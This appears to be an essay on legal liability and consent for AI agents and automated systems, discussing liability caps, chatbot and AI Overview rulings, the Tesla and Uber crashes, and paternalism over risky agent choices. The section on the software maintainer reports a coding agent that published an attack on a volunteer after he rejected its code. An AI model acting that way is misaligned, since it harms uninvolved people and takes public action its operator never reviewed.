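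Terms of service have given a discouraging answer. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for individual users limited its liability to what the user had paid for the service over the previous 12 months, or $100 if that was more. Anthropic's consumer terms used a similar formula with six months. For a customer paying $20 a month who lost $10,000, the limits would have been:

| | Period counted | Most she could recover |
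|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months | $240 |
| Anthropic | 6 months | $120 |

Neither limit applied where the law forbade it. Anthropic has told investors that its liability caps may not hold up against claims over what agents do. OpenAI's terms also sent most disputes with American consumers to private arbitration instead of court.

American courts generally enforce terms that a customer accepts by clicking a clearly labelled button, whether or not she has read them. Her consent to the $240 limit therefore requires much less than a patient's consent to surgery. Nobody has to check that she understands the limit, and she may learn of it only after losing the $10,000. With a performance record, she could work out what the limit might cost her, although it would still apply. If an agent caused a $10,000 loss in one of every 50,000 tasks and she delegated 500 tasks a year, she would be accepting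 about a 1% chance each year of losing $10,000 and recovering at most $240 from the developer.

Both companies also told users to check the AI's output before relying on it. That advice is sensible for a chatbot's answer, but people use agents largely to avoid checking every step.

### Air Canada, Google and the power of a disclaimer

Clatterbuck and colleagues (2024) write that Air Canada "could likely have evaded legal responsibility" by warning customers that its chatbot might be wrong. They are too confident about what a disclaimer can do, though they don't recommend using one because they think such warnings erode trust.

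Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after a grandmother's death. It replied that Moffatt could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page on the airline's website that said Air Canada didn't give the discount after travel. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another wasn't.

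A disclaimer can defeat such a claim by making it unreasonable for the customer to rely on the statement. The best precedent for this is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). A bank gave a favourable report on a company's finances but said that it did so "without responsibility". The company failed, and an advertising agency that had relied on the report lost money. The House of Lords held that the disclaimer protected the bank.

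But the bank was doing a favour for another business, free of charge, whereas Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website so that customers would ask about matters like fares. A small notice that answers "may not be accurate" would not have given Moffatt a reason to distrust this particular answer. British Columbia's consumer law also prohibits misleading statements by businesses, and customers can't waive its protection. A prominent warning beside the answer to confirm bereavement fares with staff would have had a much better chance of protecting the airline.

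A German ruling in 2026 casts further doubt on disclaimers. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The publishers complained on February 2, but a search eight days later still produced a similar summary. On May 28 a regional court in Munich ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google as saying that the summaries "reflect" information already on the web, but the court found that none of the linked sources connected the publishers to the companies behind the scams.

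According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that casual readers may take a self-contained statement at face value, particularly when it gives no hint that it might be unreliable. It added that having to verify every link "would significantly diminish the very utility of the feature". Terms that tell users to check everything an agent does could be criticized for the same reason.

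The ruling doesn't prove the paper wrong about Air Canada. The Munich court noted that the summary had no warning, so a clear one might have mattered. The cases also differ because Moffatt relied on a false statement, while the publishers suffered because other people might believe one. A warning to those readers might have reduced the damage, but the publishers had never agreed to bear the rest of it.

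The order is preliminary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. Other German courts have reasoned similarly. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's invented claim and a Hamm ruling based on competition law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is due to consider the Hamm ruling on appeal.

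A good performance record would not have helped the publishers either. Schneier cites tests in which AI Overviews contained mistakes about 10% of the time. That figure can help someone decide whether to rely on a summary, but it does not help Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who is suing Google because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

### The software maintainer who rejected an agent's code

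An agent can also harm strangers while working for a user who has accepted every risk. In February 2026, a coding agent wrote a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a free software project, after he rejected the agent's code. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly given it few instructions and didn't review the post before it went online.

If the operator had signed a detailed waiver after studying the agent's record for a week, the waiver would affect a dispute between the operator and the developer, but it could not take away any claim Shambaugh had. By running a public project, he had perhaps accepted some bad code and bad-tempered comments, but not a published attack on his character.

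Yao would examine the agent's logs in stages. The operator authorised a lawful general goal, the agent responded to criticism of its code by writing an attack, and it published the attack without asking. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might bear the main liability if it had let the agent publish damaging claims without review.

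The rules for collecting damages can matter more to the victim than how a court divides the blame. Suppose that false claims in such a post cost a victim $10,000, and a court holds the operator 60% responsible and the developer 40%. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, a victim who can't find the operator gets $4,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim could collect the full $10,000 from the developer, which would then have to pursue the operator for $6,000.

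Developers could help outsiders by reporting harm to third parties separately in their records. A project's volunteers could then ban agents that often cause such harm. Users have much less reason to look for these figures, since somebody else suffers the harm.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

Courts have more experience with cars that partly drive themselves than with AI agents. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and struck a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

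In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's third of a total of about $129 million. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* reports that McGee had already settled with the victims.

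Tesla's warnings to drivers might have weakened a claim by McGee if he had been hurt. Benavides and Angulo had not bought anything from Tesla or agreed to anything, so the jury only had to divide the blame for their injuries among others.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, four business groups supported the company in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for obstacles outside the lane. The groups replied that these features weren't standard in 2019, that extra automatic braking can cause other crashes, and that McGee had overridden the car's safety systems by pressing the accelerator. They believe verdicts like this will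 make companies abandon useful safety technology.

They have a fair point that a court should judge a 2019 car by what was feasible in 2019. But a company that sells a driver-assistance system can expect some drivers to stop paying attention, so McGee's recklessness doesn't by itself show that the design was reasonable. The jury's division of the blame reflects both points.

The groups also object that the $200 million in punitive damages is almost five times the compensation. That is correct for Tesla's share of the compensation, but the ratio to the $129 million total is only about 1.6. Which figure is used matters because Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensation.

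Since 2018, Tesla had been publishing a kind of performance record, the average number of miles between crashes with Autopilot on. Critics pointed out that people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer. Figures for each type of road would have been more useful to someone driving through Key Largo, but the couple beside the SUV would not have seen them, however good they were.

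### The supervisor in Uber's test car

When a company's system harms a stranger, the person supervising it may take the blame without having had much chance to prevent the harm. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue this using the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was the test driver in the Uber self-driving car that hit the pedestrian. Early reports said she had been watching a video on her phone. Vasquez said she was only listening to it and was looking at her work phone, where Uber had told her to monitor messages. Uber said she was supposed to do that only when she wasn't driving.

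The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, on a route that Vasquez had completed more than 70 times. Its software detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the crash, but kept reclassifying the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". It alerted her with 0.2 seconds left, in which a car going 39 miles per hour covers about 11 feet. Vasquez also believed that an automatic braking system was on, but Uber had disabled it. The replacement waited a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms and give the driver time to take over.

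Federal investigators concluded that Vasquez's distraction was the probable cause, and some reports found that she could have stopped in time. They also described her behaviour as typical of "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The three authors argue that Uber, unlike Vasquez, should have anticipated this. A second employee could have handled the messages while Vasquez watched the road, but that would have cost more.

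Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a lesser crime. But Uber settled with the pedestrian's family. As Stein observes, Uber could not have argued that the pedestrian had assumed the risk, because she had neither known about it nor agreed to take it.

A whistleblower said that Uber had been "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". A developer of AI agents could do the same by making users responsible for supervising everything an agent does. Suppose an agent works all night and then gives its user ten seconds to approve 40 payments. Her approval would give the developer a legal argument, but she'd have had no real chance to catch a mistake. One recommendation is to tell people clearly which safeguards are on and give them a realistic amount of time to act.

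### Risks to people nobody can ask

No developer could get consent from everyone an agent might affect, just as no driver could ask every pedestrian for permission to drive past. If all such risks required consent, people could do hardly anything. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote a more workable condition from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that imposing a risk on someone is acceptable only if the risk is part of a fair social arrangement for sharing risks and that person benefits from it.

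Ordinary driving arguably meets this condition, since most people benefit from roads and insured drivers compensate those they hit. Coding agents might meet it if they fixed many bugs in volunteers' projects and somebody paid for the occasional harm. An agent that buys every cheap concert ticket for its users offers other fans very little. A performance record could help show how large the risk is, but the condition also requires evidence about who benefits and who gets compensated.

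People who willingly take risks can also push others into taking them. The three authors mention that traffic in Chicago sometimes moves at 20 miles per hour over the speed limit, so cautious drivers have to speed because driving much slower would be dangerous. If many people used very risk-seeking agents to bid for flats or shares, cautious buyers might similarly have to take risks they dislike or drop out.

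### Whether to sell a lottery-ticket investor

Limits are hardest to justify when an adult understands a risk, wants to take it and would harm nobody else. The paper's example is a financial agent that puts all of a client's money into lottery tickets. Suppose the agent spends the client's $50,000 on 25,000 different Powerball tickets at $2 each. Each ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the jackpot, so the client's chance is about 1 in 11,700. He will probably get back a few thousand dollars in small prizes and lose the rest.

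A performance record might not deter him. If 3,000 clients used this agent in separate draws, the chance that at least one would win is about 23%. One $500 million jackpot would raise average winnings to more than $166,000 per client, although nearly all the others had lost most of their savings. The developer would have to publish the distribution of results, as the 2024 proposal recommends for travel expenses, to show what normally happens.

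If the client has seen the distribution and still wants to go ahead, stopping him for his own good would be paternalism, which the three authors acknowledge is controversial. They consider it mainly because the developer's duty of care may include keeping people from making unreasonable choices. They compare this to limiting a self-driving car's speed. They add that an informed choice makes the user partly responsible for the risk, which reduces the developer's responsibility but does not remove it.

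Other considerations support a limit. The client can't undo the loss, and at 70 he may regret what he chose at 40. If he has children to support, he is risking their future as well as his own. The agent also makes the mistake easier, because someone who had to buy 25,000 tickets at a shop counter would have time to reconsider.

The classic opposing argument comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which holds that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do or not do something. Mill allowed a bystander to seize a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the man knows about the danger, the bystander should generally let him decide. On this view, the developer should make sure that the client understands the odds and then respect his decision, since he could legally buy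 lottery tickets without an agent.

Buchak, whose carpool example favoured caution, proposes that someone choosing on another person's behalf should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless she knows that his attitude is different, in which case she should use his. This rule gives a developer a good reason to make caution the default, but no reason to refuse a client who has plainly said that he wants to gamble.

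Limits can also block sensible risks. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse a single toss because they would have an even chance of losing $750. Over 100 tosses, though, the average gain is $12,500 and the chance of losing money overall is only about 7%. An agent that can make many small bets may reasonably take some that its user would refuse as one-offs. But lottery tickets normally return less than they cost on average, so buying more of them makes an overall loss more likely.

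Mill was mainly concerned with force, and a developer that declines to sell a product forces nobody to do anything. The client can go to a competitor or buy the tickets himself. The refusal would be more troubling if a few companies supplied nearly all agents and all imposed the same limits. Refusing to build the lottery investor would still be easy to justify, since its strategy is a poor one for almost anyone. American brokers must already have a reasonable basis to believe that an investment they recommend is suitable for at least some investors.

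For less extreme products, a developer could limit how much the user can lose. The developer might let the client spend 1% of his savings ($500) on lottery tickets, and require him to decide again a week later before the agent spends more. He could still gamble, but most of his savings would be safe if he changed his mind.
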